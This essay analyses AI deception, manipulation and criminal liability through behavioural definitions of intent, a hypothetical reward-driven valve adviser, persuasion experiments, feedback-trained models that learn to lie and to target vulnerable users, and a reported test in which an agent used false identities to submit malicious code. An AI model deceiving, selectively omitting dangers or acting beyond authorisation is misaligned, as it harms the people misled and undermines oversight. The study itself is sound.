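### Intention and deception defined by behaviour

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define intention without mentioning minds. They use causal models, which are diagrams with rules for how each variable affects the others. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent once the outcome was guaranteed. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and she would not bother if they were sure to grow anyway.

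The definition separates aims from side effects. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If he were certain to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

Criminal lawyers will find this narrow because, as Ward and colleagues say, it captures only direct intent. It leaves out indirect intent, which covers side effects that are almost certain. An English jury could convict a man of murder for blowing up an airliner to claim the insurance on its cargo, even if he did not care whether the passengers died.

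A related definition of deception comes from *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), by Francis Rhys Ward and three co-authors. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, restate it for two agents, S and T. S deceives T about a statement if:

- S intentionally causes T's decision;
- T believes the statement, and it is false;
- S does not believe the statement.

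Belief is also defined by behaviour here. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement was true, and would act differently if it had observed that the statement was false. S can deceive T by saying true things or by leaving things out. A hallucination, a falsehood that a language model produces by mistake, is not deception.

A small war game in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) shows how the conditions work together. A defender is strong 90% of the time and weak 10%. An opponent, who cannot see which, wants to attack only a weak defender. The defender gets 2 points if it is not attacked, and 1 point for holding its ground when strong or retreating when weak.

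The defender's best policy is always to hold its ground, and the opponent's is to attack only if it sees a retreat. When a weak defender holds its ground, the opponent acts as though the defender were strong, so the opponent has a false belief. The defender scores 2 for avoiding the attack, compared with 1 for an honest retreat. If the opponent were certain not to attack, the defender would retreat and score 3. It therefore holds its ground to prevent the attack, deceiving the opponent without making any statement.

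These conditions cover two of the three questions about Owen: whether Ruth had a false belief and whether he relied on it. They do not cover the third, whether the false belief concerned the harm. By this definition, Julia deceived Mark, although he was not her instrument. So even if an AI system deceived its reader, the reader was not necessarily its innocent agent.

### The dangerous valve

Suppose a factory uses an AI adviser that scores 10 points whenever a technician opens a certain valve, because the owner wants to keep production moving. The valve is dangerous, and the adviser's data show it. The adviser can output one of three reports:

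- a full report, which describes the danger;
- a selective report, which gives true readings from quiet days and leaves out a failed pressure test;
- a lie, which says that the valve passed the test.

The adviser's score drops by 0.1 points if it selects the readings, which takes extra computing, and by 4 if it tells the lie, because the factory checks statements and penalises false ones. The adviser "picks" a report only in the sense that the program outputs the one with the highest expected score.

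| Report | Technician opens the valve | Cost | Expected score | Expected score if he opens it 5% of the time whatever he reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 5% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Selective | 60% | 0.1 | 5.9 | 0.4 |
| Lie | 90% | 4 | 5.0 | −3.5 |

The adviser picks the selective report. To find out why, we can imagine a technician who already knows everything in the full report and opens the valve 5% of the time whatever the adviser tells him. Leaving out the pressure test now gains the adviser nothing and still carries a penalty of 0.1, so it picks the full report, which shows that its original choice depended on the technician's ignorance.

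That answers the question about reliance without asking anyone about motives. The adviser also meets the behavioural test for not believing the valve is safe. If the valve were safe, and a full report saying so got it opened 95% of the time, the full report would score 9.5 and the adviser would gain nothing by leaving anything out.

But it does not intend, in the narrow sense, to injure anybody. An explosion adds nothing to its score, and the selective report would still score highest even if an explosion were certain. The injury is like Alice's car. A human adviser who did the same thing would still be in serious trouble, because he foresaw the danger and hid it from the person who had to face it.

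The factory's penalty for lying changes the adviser's method more than the result. Without it, the lie would score 9 and the adviser would pick it. Any penalty above 3.1 makes the selective report score higher than the lie. Fewer technicians then open the valve, though 60% still do. The adviser is also harder to catch, because every sentence in the selective report is true. To get the full report, the owner would have to deduct more than 5.5 for the selective report and more than 8.5 for the lie, or stop rewarding opened valves.

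Ward and colleagues' main test differs slightly because it holds fixed the outcome that the agent achieved. If the valve were sure to be opened, the full report would score 10, the selective one 9.9 and the lie 6. The adviser would then pick the full report, which shows that it had been trying to get the valve opened. An honest salesman also tries to make a sale, so that finding alone does not distinguish persuasion from use. Another of their examples comes closer to doing so. A recommendation program can keep a viewer watching by matching his tastes or by showing him addictive material, and they model a hypothetical viewer who is not tempted by the addictive material.

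It also matters whether the adviser says more or less when the technician already knows the facts. Suppose the valve is safe, a one-line note gets it opened 40% of the time, and a full report gets it opened 80% of the time but lowers the adviser's score by 0.1. The adviser picks the full report, which scores 7.9 against 4 for the note. If the technician already knows the facts and opens the valve 80% of the time regardless, the adviser picks the note, which scores 8 against 7.9. Choosing the report also depended on the technician's ignorance, but the adviser was removing that ignorance, as a good teacher does. The dangerous adviser instead tells the technician more once his ignorance no longer raises the adviser's score.

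Suppose the owner instead has the first adviser scored by a reviewer who never learns what the technician did. The reviewer marks each report for accuracy and completeness, giving the full report 9, the selective one 4 and the lie 0. After the same deductions as before, the scores are 9, 3.9 and −4. The adviser picks the full report whether the technician is ignorant or fully informed, because his response doesn't affect the score.

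Accuracy scoring is only as good as the reviewer, though. Suppose the reviewer checks only that each sentence is true, and likes short reports, so he gives the selective report 9 and the full one 7. The adviser now picks the selective report, by 8.9 to 7, and technicians open the dangerous valve 60% of the time, as before. The test finds nothing, because the adviser would have picked the same report for a technician who knew everything. The adviser is therefore not using the technicians' ignorance, even though they are misled just as badly.

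### Manipulation as a wider category

Some researchers prefer to define manipulation, a broader category of bad influence that includes deception. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes manipulation along four dimensions and explains why each is awkward to include in a definition.

The first factor is incentive. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. But it may never learn to exploit that incentive, and a system with random settings could manipulate someone without any incentive, though this is very improbable. The second factor is intent. A system is said to have intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. Researchers do not agree on how to measure intent. But a definition of manipulation that leaves it out will include a system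 that misleads someone once while trying out random actions.

Covertness is the degree to which the person does not know how the system is trying to influence him. It differs from the ignorance that makes someone an innocent agent. If the technician read on a notice above the screen that the adviser earned points for opened valves, the influence would be much less covert. He might become more suspicious, but he still would not know what he was doing when he opened the valve unless he learned about the failed pressure test.

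Judging harm requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and people disagree about which changes are bad. An exploding valve is clearly bad. But a tutoring program that reorders mathematics exercises is also designed to change its users' minds, and most of them would be grateful. Carroll and colleagues point out that classifying all intentional influence as manipulation would include such programs. They also give an example of misleading someone with the truth, in which a person is kept off a plane by being told about real recent plane crashes.

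Definitions of AI deception and manipulation from the past year or so differ on whether intent is required. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, does not require it, and counts a signal as deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs that change the receiver's behaviour in the signaller's favour. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes manipulation as "deliberately" bypassing a person's capacity to reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness, and acknowledges that this is hard to separate from legitimate influence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of chatbots with concealed aims, requires that the objective itself be hidden from the user.

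All of these would probably cover the adviser that earns points for opened valves, if its score counts as a goal and the technician does not know about it. None clearly covers the adviser with the careless reviewer, although that adviser sends out the same report. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which criticises research on scheming by AI systems, says that a deceiver must mislead another agent "with false information" while privately holding an accurate picture. The second requirement is sensible, but the first, taken literally, would exclude the selective report, perhaps unintentionally.

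### Trying the test on real models

In the valve example, we know what the adviser scores points for, which is the most important fact. People outside a company normally don't know this about a commercial system, and the developers may not know what their training has produced. One version of Ward and colleagues' test doesn't require knowing the goal. The tester fixes an outcome, watches whether the system's behaviour changes, and counts the outcome as intended if it does.

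The test was tried on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. A user said he thought he was having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call emergency services and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was already on its way, it told him to chew the aspirin. According to the test, its first answer was meant to get him an ambulance, which seems a fair description.

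Another trial gave a misleading result. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When he added that he already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, because its behaviour changed once he said he already knew. More likely, the extra sentence drew attention to the text's subject and triggered a refusal.

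A tester can set an outcome for a language model only by changing the text it receives, and the new text may change several things at once. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains that a changed prompt may alter what the model treats as true, lead it to play a role, or give it a reason to mislead, and that it is hard to tell which has happened.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, by the independent researcher Shkolnikov (2026), describes the closest experiment to the valve test on current models. He adapted an earlier study in which a model plays Alpha, an automated trader that has received a secret tip about a merger and traded on it. Alpha then has to say whether non-public information reached it before the announcement. In one version its manager, Amy, knows only what Alpha reports about the trade, while in the other she has already seen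 the message containing the tip.

Shkolnikov used two models whose inner workings can be inspected, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. This let him measure how strongly each favoured "yes" or "no" before the software picked an answer. The software often picks partly at random, so it can output a false answer that the model ranked below the true one.

With no money at stake either way, Gemma's preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher when Amy did not know, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. So the reader's ignorance made a difference, as it does for the valve adviser. But the size of the effect depended heavily on the question's wording. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positive wording, but only 8 and 1 with negative wording.

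Further trials make it harder to read this as a plan. Shkolnikov told the models that Alpha's objective was to maximise returns, and varied whether concealment would keep the profits or lose them. A system like the valve adviser would conceal more in the first case and less in the second. With positive wording, the objective increased Gemma's concealment by 12 points when concealment kept the profits and by 3 when it lost them, and Qwen's by 9 and 4. He treats this comparison as exploratory because checks on whether the models had registered the payoffs fell short. A model that had only learned how people in stories behave might also hide things from a manager who doesn't know about them, but not from one who does.

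The test has a different weakness when training selected the behavior. Suppose the factory trains its adviser on ratings from technicians, who mark down long warnings because they find them tiresome. After enough training, the adviser leaves warnings out. It doesn't estimate whether anyone will open a valve, and it leaves the warnings out even when told that the technician already knows the danger. By the test, the adviser is not using the technician, even though its habit exists because it pleased people who did not know what information they were missing.

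In 2023, Carroll and colleagues argued that systems trained to win approval probably have an incentive to win it by any available means. They suggested that chatbots may sound authoritative when they are wrong because a confident tone fools the people who rate them. They made the same argument about programs trained to hold users' attention, which may learn to promote whatever makes people angry. A system can learn either behavior without planning it.

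One could instead apply the test to the training and ask whether the adviser would have learned to leave out the danger if its raters had known about it. Those raters would presumably have marked down a report that omitted it. This seems to me the right question for such an adviser, but answering it means training a second system with better-informed raters, which is expensive.

Sahbane and colleagues tried something similar on a tiny scale by training an agent as if its signals could not affect the other player. In the war game, it learned to be honest. In a second game, one player knew a number that the other had to guess, and both usually gained from a correct guess. The method failed here because an agent trained as if it had no influence has no reason to learn to pass on useful information. A different method checked every possible situation for deception, which was feasible only because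 the game was small, and rejected deceptive policies. This method kept the honest signals.

The test does not catch harmful errors that nothing selected for. A system may confuse two serial numbers and tell the technician that the valve passed inspection. He is as ignorant as if the system had lied, and the explosion is as bad. The test correctly shows that the error did not depend on his ignorance, so a good result is no evidence that the advice is safe.

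### The misprinted map

If a misprinted map leads a driver into a river, the driver is not the map's innocent agent, because the map has no purpose and only a person could use him. The objection is that every AI system is like the map. On this view, an AI system may produce the words a poisoner would choose, but without a poisoner's intention it is a defective object.

Shkolnikov supports the objection with a good example, a machine that tosses two coins. One coin determines whether the machine says it will trade on secret information, and the other whether it says it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the result looks like a plan to cheat and conceal it. Anyone who judged by the words alone would call the machine a deceiver, though neither coin has any connection with what the user believes.

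Behavioural definitions have the opposite problem, because they make it too easy to count a system as having intentions. Ward and colleagues accept that their test could ascribe intent to a very broad range of systems, and say it is better suited to systems that more closely resemble rational agents. A thermostat stops heating once the room is warm, so by the test alone it intends the warmth, though few people would hold it responsible for anything.

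Still, the valve adviser differs from the misprinted map in a way that matters to the reader. The map shows everyone the same wrong road. Suppose a navigation app scores points when drivers take a toll road, and it hides the free road from visitors but shows it to local people, who would notice if it were missing. The app has no more of a mind than the map, but it misleads the drivers who don't know the area, and correcting one error would leave in place the scoring that caused it.

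A more careful objection is that the model's objective came from somewhere else. Shkolnikov compares a model to a person who reads out a misleading script as instructed. The strategy came from the script, so the deception does not show that she had a deceptive aim of her own. In his experiment, the goal and the tactic always either came from the prompt or could have come from the training data.

That is a strong point against blaming the model, but the law on innocent agents suggests that it does not settle whether anyone used the listener. If the person reading the script did not know it was false, she is also an instrument, and whoever wrote it acted through both her and the listener. A hired killer also gets his aim from someone else. Knowing where an aim came from helps to identify who is to blame, but it does not change the technician's position.

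The objection is right about guilt. Control in the German sense requires knowledge, and a program's sensitivity to danger is at most a substitute for knowledge. *AI Crime*, a research project on harmful AI agents at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, proposes placing them between persons and things. It argues that they may act intentionally but, like children, be incapable of guilt. On that view, the valve adviser could use the technician without being a criminal.

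*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) treats features of an AI system as evidence about the people who built and ran it, without saying that the system intends anything. Goal-directedness stands in for intent, prediction for foresight, and safety features for the care that the law expects. For the valve adviser, a court would look at the 10 points for each opened valve, the estimate that 60% of technicians would open it after the selective report, and the penalty that covered false statements but not the missing pressure test.

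## What experiments show about AI advice and human action

The valve example used an assumed figure of 60% for the share of technicians who would open a dangerous valve after reading a selective report. To show that a real system uses people in this way, researchers would need evidence that it produces misleading text, that readers believe the text, and that they act on it. Researchers have run large experiments on each point, but few cover all three, and hardly any involve an act that could hurt somebody.

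### Persuasion and accuracy

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 UK adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 language models, each instructed to argue for a set position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Compared with a control group, models told to rely on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points on average, while those told only to be as persuasive as possible moved them by 8.3. Adapting the arguments to a participant's personal details added less than a point.

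The researchers then used another language model to check 466,769 factual claims, after comparing a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims accurate, but the more persuasive set-ups tended to be less accurate. For one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to use information, compared with 78% when it was given other instructions.

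The false claims probably weren't what persuaded people. The most likely explanation for them is that a model under pressure to produce many claims gets more of them wrong. Across the whole study, false claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers had allowed for the total number of claims. Telling one model to make facts up also made it no more persuasive, though this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

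*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by several of the same researchers, reports four experiments comparing AI systems with expert human persuaders. The 6,923 participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Competitive debaters, four of them world champions, moved opinions on UK policy by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation. When the researchers limited an AI system to the debaters' speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had been coached.

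Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up". Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. This suggests that a deceptive adviser could easily mislead these participants, but it does not show that deception explains the AI systems' success.

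Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI systems' average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline matters much more to a political party than to an adviser who needs someone to open a valve the same day.

### From opinions to money

In the fourth of these experiments, 2,888 people talked to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, to a professional fundraiser, or to a chatbot about an unrelated topic. The 18 fundraisers came from a company that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. Everyone could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the unrelated chat, the fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence. When the researchers offered people a new bonus about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect either effect.

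This is good evidence that talking with an AI system can change what people do, at least when a pound is at stake. It isn't evidence that Claude used the donors as innocent agents, because they knew they were giving money to a charity. If Claude exaggerated what a pound could achieve, it misled them about a reason for giving, as Iago misled Othello about a reason for killing.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, from Google DeepMind, comes closer to the subject because its researchers gave the model a hidden aim. They recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the United States and India to consider a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. About a third read a set of one-sided cards. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers had secretly told to favour one option. They also told it to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in one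 version, and not to deceive people or invent facts in the other.

Gemini used at least one such technique in 30.3% of its replies on public policy when instructed to, and in 8.8% when it was not. The extra manipulation had surprisingly little effect. In the investment study, both versions changed more minds than the cards did and got more people to stake a small bonus on their chosen strategy, with no significant difference between the two versions. The manipulative version did better on some other measures, such as changing people's preferences between supplements.

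Appeals to fear and guilt were even correlated with less change of opinion, although Gemini may have used them more often with people who were already resisting. Still, the correlation is a reason not to judge how much a system controls its readers by counting the manipulative phrases in its output.

Some participants did have a false belief about what they were doing, because the organisations they thought they were donating to did not exist. But the researchers gave them that belief and corrected it afterwards, so it is not evidence about Gemini.

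### Training a model on its readers' approval

The model did not learn from the participant's reaction in any of these conversations. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a model does. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on approval and disapproval from users simulated by other language models.

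In one scenario, a simulated user wondered whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Users who went ahead enjoyed it and gave better ratings. The model learned to leave out the harms, and many more users went ahead. In another, the model's attempts to book a ticket failed, but the user could not see this. The model learned to say the booking had succeeded.

In another version of the experiment, only 2% of the users seeking a kind of therapy were gullible and dependent, and those users rewarded bad advice. The model learned to encourage destructive wishes in them while behaving properly with everybody else, much like the navigation app that hides the free road only from visitors. An inspector who tested the model as an ordinary, sensible user would probably have found nothing wrong.

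This experiment covers the whole sequence from misleading text to harmful action, but both the adviser and the user are programs. The researchers also designed the simulated users so that bad advice would be rewarded, and they describe the scenario about trying something harmful as unrealistic. The experiment shows what this kind of training can produce if some users reward bad advice, but it doesn't measure how many real users do.

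The 2025 study of political persuasion included a partial test with real people. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a model that predicted which reply would change a person's mind most. They then had it choose each reply from at least a dozen candidates. With Meta's open models, this made the conversations 2.3 points more persuasive, while the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points. Nobody had asked for less accuracy, but choosing replies for their effect on readers was enough to cause this small fall.

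### People who acted on what a chatbot told them

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies real conversations instead of staged ones. It identifies users who adopted false beliefs that an AI assistant had endorsed, and who then filed documents, ended relationships, moved away or confronted people they took for conspirators. Most still held the belief when they described what they had done. Other users regretted sending personal messages that the assistant had drafted, using phrases such as "it wasn't me".

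A court would probably answer that it was, because someone who reads a message and sends it knows what it says, even if she later dislikes the tone. Filing a document is a better candidate for innocent agency. A man who formally accuses his neighbour of a plot may not know that the accusation is false, and its falsity makes the act wrong.

Even then, it matters who created the belief. An assistant that endorses a suspicion the user brought to the conversation is more like the psychiatrist who let his patient keep believing he was going blind than like H and P, who invented the Cat King. The BGH convicted the psychiatrist, but largely because of his other actions.

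These cases have the realism that the experiments lack, but there is no comparison group, so they cannot show what the users would have done without the assistant. The method also detects harm only when a user mentions it in the conversation. It therefore misses users who never find out that they were misled, and they are the ones most like the deceived nurse.

### The maintainer who refused

On 4 August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, disclosed that some of its tests had affected people who were not part of them. It had been giving hacking challenges to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. In 10 of 122 attempts, an agent did something on the live internet that nobody had authorised. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

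In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, whose code anyone may inspect and propose changes to. The agent proposed its code under a false identity and created a second one to support the first. According to SC Media, another person who had already judged the code malicious re-examined it with Claude's help and reached the same conclusion. The project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, refused the code. Alspach (2026) stresses in *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* that nobody had told the agent to deceive people.

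If the maintainer had accepted the code, believing it harmless, he would have been in the same position as a nurse who believed Catherine Michael, because he would have been mistaken about the thing that made the act harmful. The invented supporter would not have worked on a maintainer who knew what the code was. A human hacker who had submitted the code and was waiting for approval could well be guilty of an attempt.

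In a passage Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, the institute says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. That knowledge matters because a human trainee who thought the maintainer was a character in an exercise would not intend to harm anyone through him.

The institute also warned that its own design choices had partly enabled the behaviour, according to SC Media's *AI agents caught using social engineering in UK security tests*. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how often agents behave this way in ordinary use, but it does show that an agent can try to act through an unwitting person without anyone suggesting it.

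### Whom people blame

Judges often rely on common sense to decide what caused a harm, so ordinary people's reactions are worth knowing. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave British and American participants short stories about a bank hack and asked them to rate from 0 to 100 how much each party caused the losses. In the first story, a user asks an AI system to make money and it chooses to hack bank accounts. The 50 people who read it gave the AI 80 and the user 42. Another group, who read that the user had ordered the hacking, gave the AI 62 and the user 82.

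A later study with 160 people reversed the roles. When the AI told a person to make money by hacking banks, and he did so, participants rated his blame at about 87 and the AI's at about 57. When the AI told him only to make money, and he came up with the hacking himself, the AI's rating fell to about 25. This result is close to the default rule for free and informed acts.

None of the stories has the AI deceive the person about what he is doing. A new study could have the AI tell him that the bank was paying him to test its security. If people share the intuition behind innocent agency, his score should fall sharply and the AI's should rise. This study would be easy to run and more relevant to advisers than any of the existing five.

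The scores also depend on how much background the story includes. When participants read that the developer had found in testing that the system could attack banks, and had released it anyway, they gave the developer 78 for causing the losses. Adding a developer lowered the user's scores but hardly affected the AI's. In the version where the AI chose the hacking, describing the AI as two components instead of one system cut the user's score for causing the losses from 51 to 25. The user had done the same thing under both descriptions, so lawyers should be cautious about treating these numbers as considered judgments.

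### What an average shift leaves out

The persuasion experiments measured opinions, preferences and small payments. They were not designed to measure whether a person was mistaken about the harm in her own act, and most of them involved no harm.

| Evidence | Misleading text | Belief | Action | Mistake about the act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Some inaccurate claims | Opinions moved | Not tested | Not tested |
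| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Some inaccurate claims | Opinions moved | Gifts of up to £1 | Donors knew they were giving to charity |
| Williams and colleagues | Lies and omissions | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated users did not hear about the harms |
| *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* | Manipulative techniques, not always false | Preferences moved | Petitions and small sums | Only the researchers' cover story |
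| *Who's in Charge?* | Endorsed false beliefs | Users described it | Users described it | Possible in some cases |
| UK AI Security Institute | False identities | The maintainer refused | None | He would not have known the code was malicious |

People can also change their opinions for good reasons. Someone who learns three true facts about a housing policy may shift by 13 points, and someone who hears three false claims may shift by the same amount. The average shift is the same in both cases, but only the second person has been deceived. Even she may fully understand what she is doing when she signs a petition.

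An average also doesn't describe any particular person. A mean shift of 13 points could come from everybody moving by 13, or from a quarter of the group moving by 52 while the rest stayed where they were. In the 2026 study, 48% of people who opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI system, about 16.5 percentage points more than after talking to a human persuader. So only about a third of those who switched after talking to the AI may have been people who would not have switched after talking to a human. A court could not tell from these figures whether a particular person was one of them.

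### An experiment that would show it

Suppose participants choose between two settings for a computer task, blue and green. Choosing green takes 50p from another participant, though the researchers quietly repay it later. An AI adviser has this information and instructions to get as many people as possible to choose green, but no instructions about what to disclose or conceal.

A randomly chosen half of the participants receive a reliable notice about the 50p before they choose. Separately, the researchers tell the adviser, at random, either that the participant has seen the notice or that she has not, whether or not this is true. Just before choosing, each participant answers several questions about the settings, including whether either costs anybody money.

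If 60% of the people without the notice choose green and only 20% of those with it do, then at least 40 of every 60 people who chose green without the notice would have refused if they had known what it said. This assumes that nearly all of those 60 thought nobody would lose anything by their choice. For one of them picked at random, the chance that ignorance made the difference is therefore at least two in three. An average shift in opinion cannot support that conclusion.

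The rest of the evidence comes from the adviser's messages. If it mentions the 50p to 5% of the people it has been told are ignorant, but to 70% of those it has been told already know, its silence depends on the first group's ignorance. If the rate is 5% in both groups, it leaves the information out for some other reason, and the participants were misinformed but not used in this sense.

Another group should choose without advice. If 60% of them also pick green, the adviser only failed to correct a mistake people would have made anyway, as Owen did when he sold Ruth the bottle without saying anything. If only 30% do, the adviser caused many of the harmful choices.

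The researchers would also have to repeat everything with several wordings, because phrasing made a large difference in Shkolnikov's experiment with the automated trader. A system that hides the 50p under only one phrasing may be reacting to that phrasing, and having to recruit new participants would be a much smaller problem than drawing a wrong conclusion about what the system does.

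## Who answers when an AI system acts through people

Suppose researchers ran the experiment with the blue and green settings and found that the AI adviser hid the 50p only from people who did not know about it. Those people would be as innocent as the deceived nurse. The law holds Catherine Michael responsible for what the nurse did. With the AI adviser, the candidates are the program, the user who typed an instruction, the deployer (the business that put the program to use) and the developer (the company that built it), and possibly none of them wanted anyone to lose 50p.

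### The machine as the innocent agent

Criminal lawyers have also considered the reverse case, in which a person acts through a machine and the machine is the innocent agent. Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli criminal lawyer, set out three models of liability in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010).

In the first, he compares an AI system to a small child or an insane person, who can carry out an act but cannot be guilty of it. The perpetrator is the programmer or user who exploits it, such as a programmer who designs a factory robot to burn the factory down at night. In the second, the programmer or user did not intend the offence but is liable because it was a natural and probable consequence of how they built or used the system. In the third, the system itself is the offender.

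The first model reaches the right result for the programmer, but it may not need the idea of an innocent agent. In *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, Coco (2026) objects that an AI system is not a person. Nobody uses it "like an instrument", he writes, because "it is an instrument". He would therefore say the programmer committed the crime directly, but he admits that the difference hardly matters, because the programmer is a perpetrator either way. Coco also rejects the third model, arguing that a machine has no guilty mind and cannot experience punishment.

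The distinction matters more when other people are involved. Coco imagines a cyberwarfare specialist who secretly corrupts the training data of an enemy's targeting system so that it mistakes hospitals for military targets. The enemy's forces deploy the system, and it attacks civilians. For Coco, the specialist has used the weapon much as he would use a trigger. But the officers who deployed it are people, and they did not know it was corrupted, so even on Coco's view of machines, the specialist could have committed the crime through the officers.

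In another of his scenarios, an engineer designs a social media algorithm to promote posts that incite violence against a minority, and mobs attack its members. The rioters know whom they are attacking and that it is wrong, so under the default rule the engineer is closer to an instigator. The officers, unlike the rioters, lack the knowledge that would make them responsible.

### People hired by a machine

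Hallevy's first model requires a guilty programmer or user. Joshua Krook, a researcher at the University of Antwerp, has written about what happens when there isn't one. Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* summarises his paper and describes RentAHuman, a platform where AI agents can post jobs for people, such as attending meetings, photographing places and delivering items.

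Krook worries that an AI agent could divide a criminal plan into errands that are each lawful on their own. In his example of a terrorist attack, one person rents storage space, another buys a backpack, and others buy materials, choose a venue and get tickets, all without knowing about the plan. In another example, a user tells an agent to make him lots of money, and the agent creates an illegal pyramid scheme. It hires people to set up the company and organise meetings, and the user is shocked when he finds out.

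Some of these workers are not innocent agents in the usual sense. Someone who buys a backpack carries out no part of an attack, unlike the deceived nurse, who would have given the poison herself. If the user carries out the attack himself, he is an ordinary perpetrator who had unwitting help. Prosecutors need the doctrine of innocent agency when a courier delivers a bomb believing it is a birthday present, because the courier's act is part of the crime.

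The pyramid scheme is a harder case. Suppose the workers who collect the money honestly believe the business is lawful, the user did not want a fraud, and the developer did not foresee one. Then there is no guilty person to whom a court could attribute the workers' acts. Beardsley, the New York judge, thought it absurd to find a crime but no criminal. A modern court would probably find no fraud, because nobody was dishonest, just as the pharmacist who mislabels a bottle by accident commits no murder.

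That is logically consistent but little comfort to the people who lost money. A mislabelled bottle is also usually an isolated mistake, whereas an AI agent may find the same profitable scheme whenever it gets the same instruction.

### Twenty verdicts

In five scenarios, Krook judges whether the user, the AI system, the developer and the hired worker would each be liable under existing law, mainly English law.

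| Scenario | User | AI system | Developer | Hired worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent pursues a lawful goal by criminal means | No | No | No | Depends on knowledge |
| A user gets round the safeguards to commit a crime | Yes | No | Possibly, for criminal negligence | Depends on knowledge |
| Nobody can identify the user | No | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Several users instruct the agent | Depends on intent | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
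| Agents recruit other agents, which hire people | Depends on intent | No | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

Krook counts one outcome in which someone is clearly liable, ten in which liability depends on a mental state such as knowledge, and nine in which the actor is not liable. Help Net Security reports the same totals. These totals match the table only if you count the two "unlikely" verdicts as conditional and the "very unlikely" one as no liability.

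The totals overstate the gap. Five of the nine negative verdicts concern the AI system, which Krook assumes throughout cannot be prosecuted. Another concerns the unidentified user, but someone who orders a robbery through an agent is guilty even if the police never find him. Failing to find him is a problem of detection, which also arises in crimes that don't involve AI.

Everybody can escape liability in the first scenario if the hired workers know nothing, and in the last two if the users had no criminal aim. But in that case the last two are more complicated versions of the first. So there is one gap in liability, which arises when a system does something criminal that no person intended, knew about or was culpably careless about.

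Some of Krook's English law is wrong. He writes that nobody charged Cogan in *Cogan and Leak*, but a jury convicted him. Two other errors affect his verdicts. He relies on *Chan Wing-Siu* (1985), under which someone involved in one crime could be liable for a further crime that he foresaw as possible. The Supreme Court abandoned that rule in *R v Jogee* (2016), and foresight is now only evidence of an intention to assist or encourage. A user who merely foresees that an agent might go too far is therefore less exposed to liability than Krook suggests. Krook also says that people who help with a planned crime are generally liable only if it goes ahead. But since the Serious Crime Act 2007, intentionally encouraging or assisting an offence has been a crime whether or not anyone commits it, so a worker who knowingly helps is more exposed than he suggests.

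### Chail and the chatbot called Sarai

Soon after eight on Christmas morning in 2021, a police officer met Jaswant Singh Chail, 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. Chail was wearing a metal mask and carrying a loaded crossbow, and he said he was there to kill the Queen. He later pleaded guilty to three offences, one under the Treason Act 1842.

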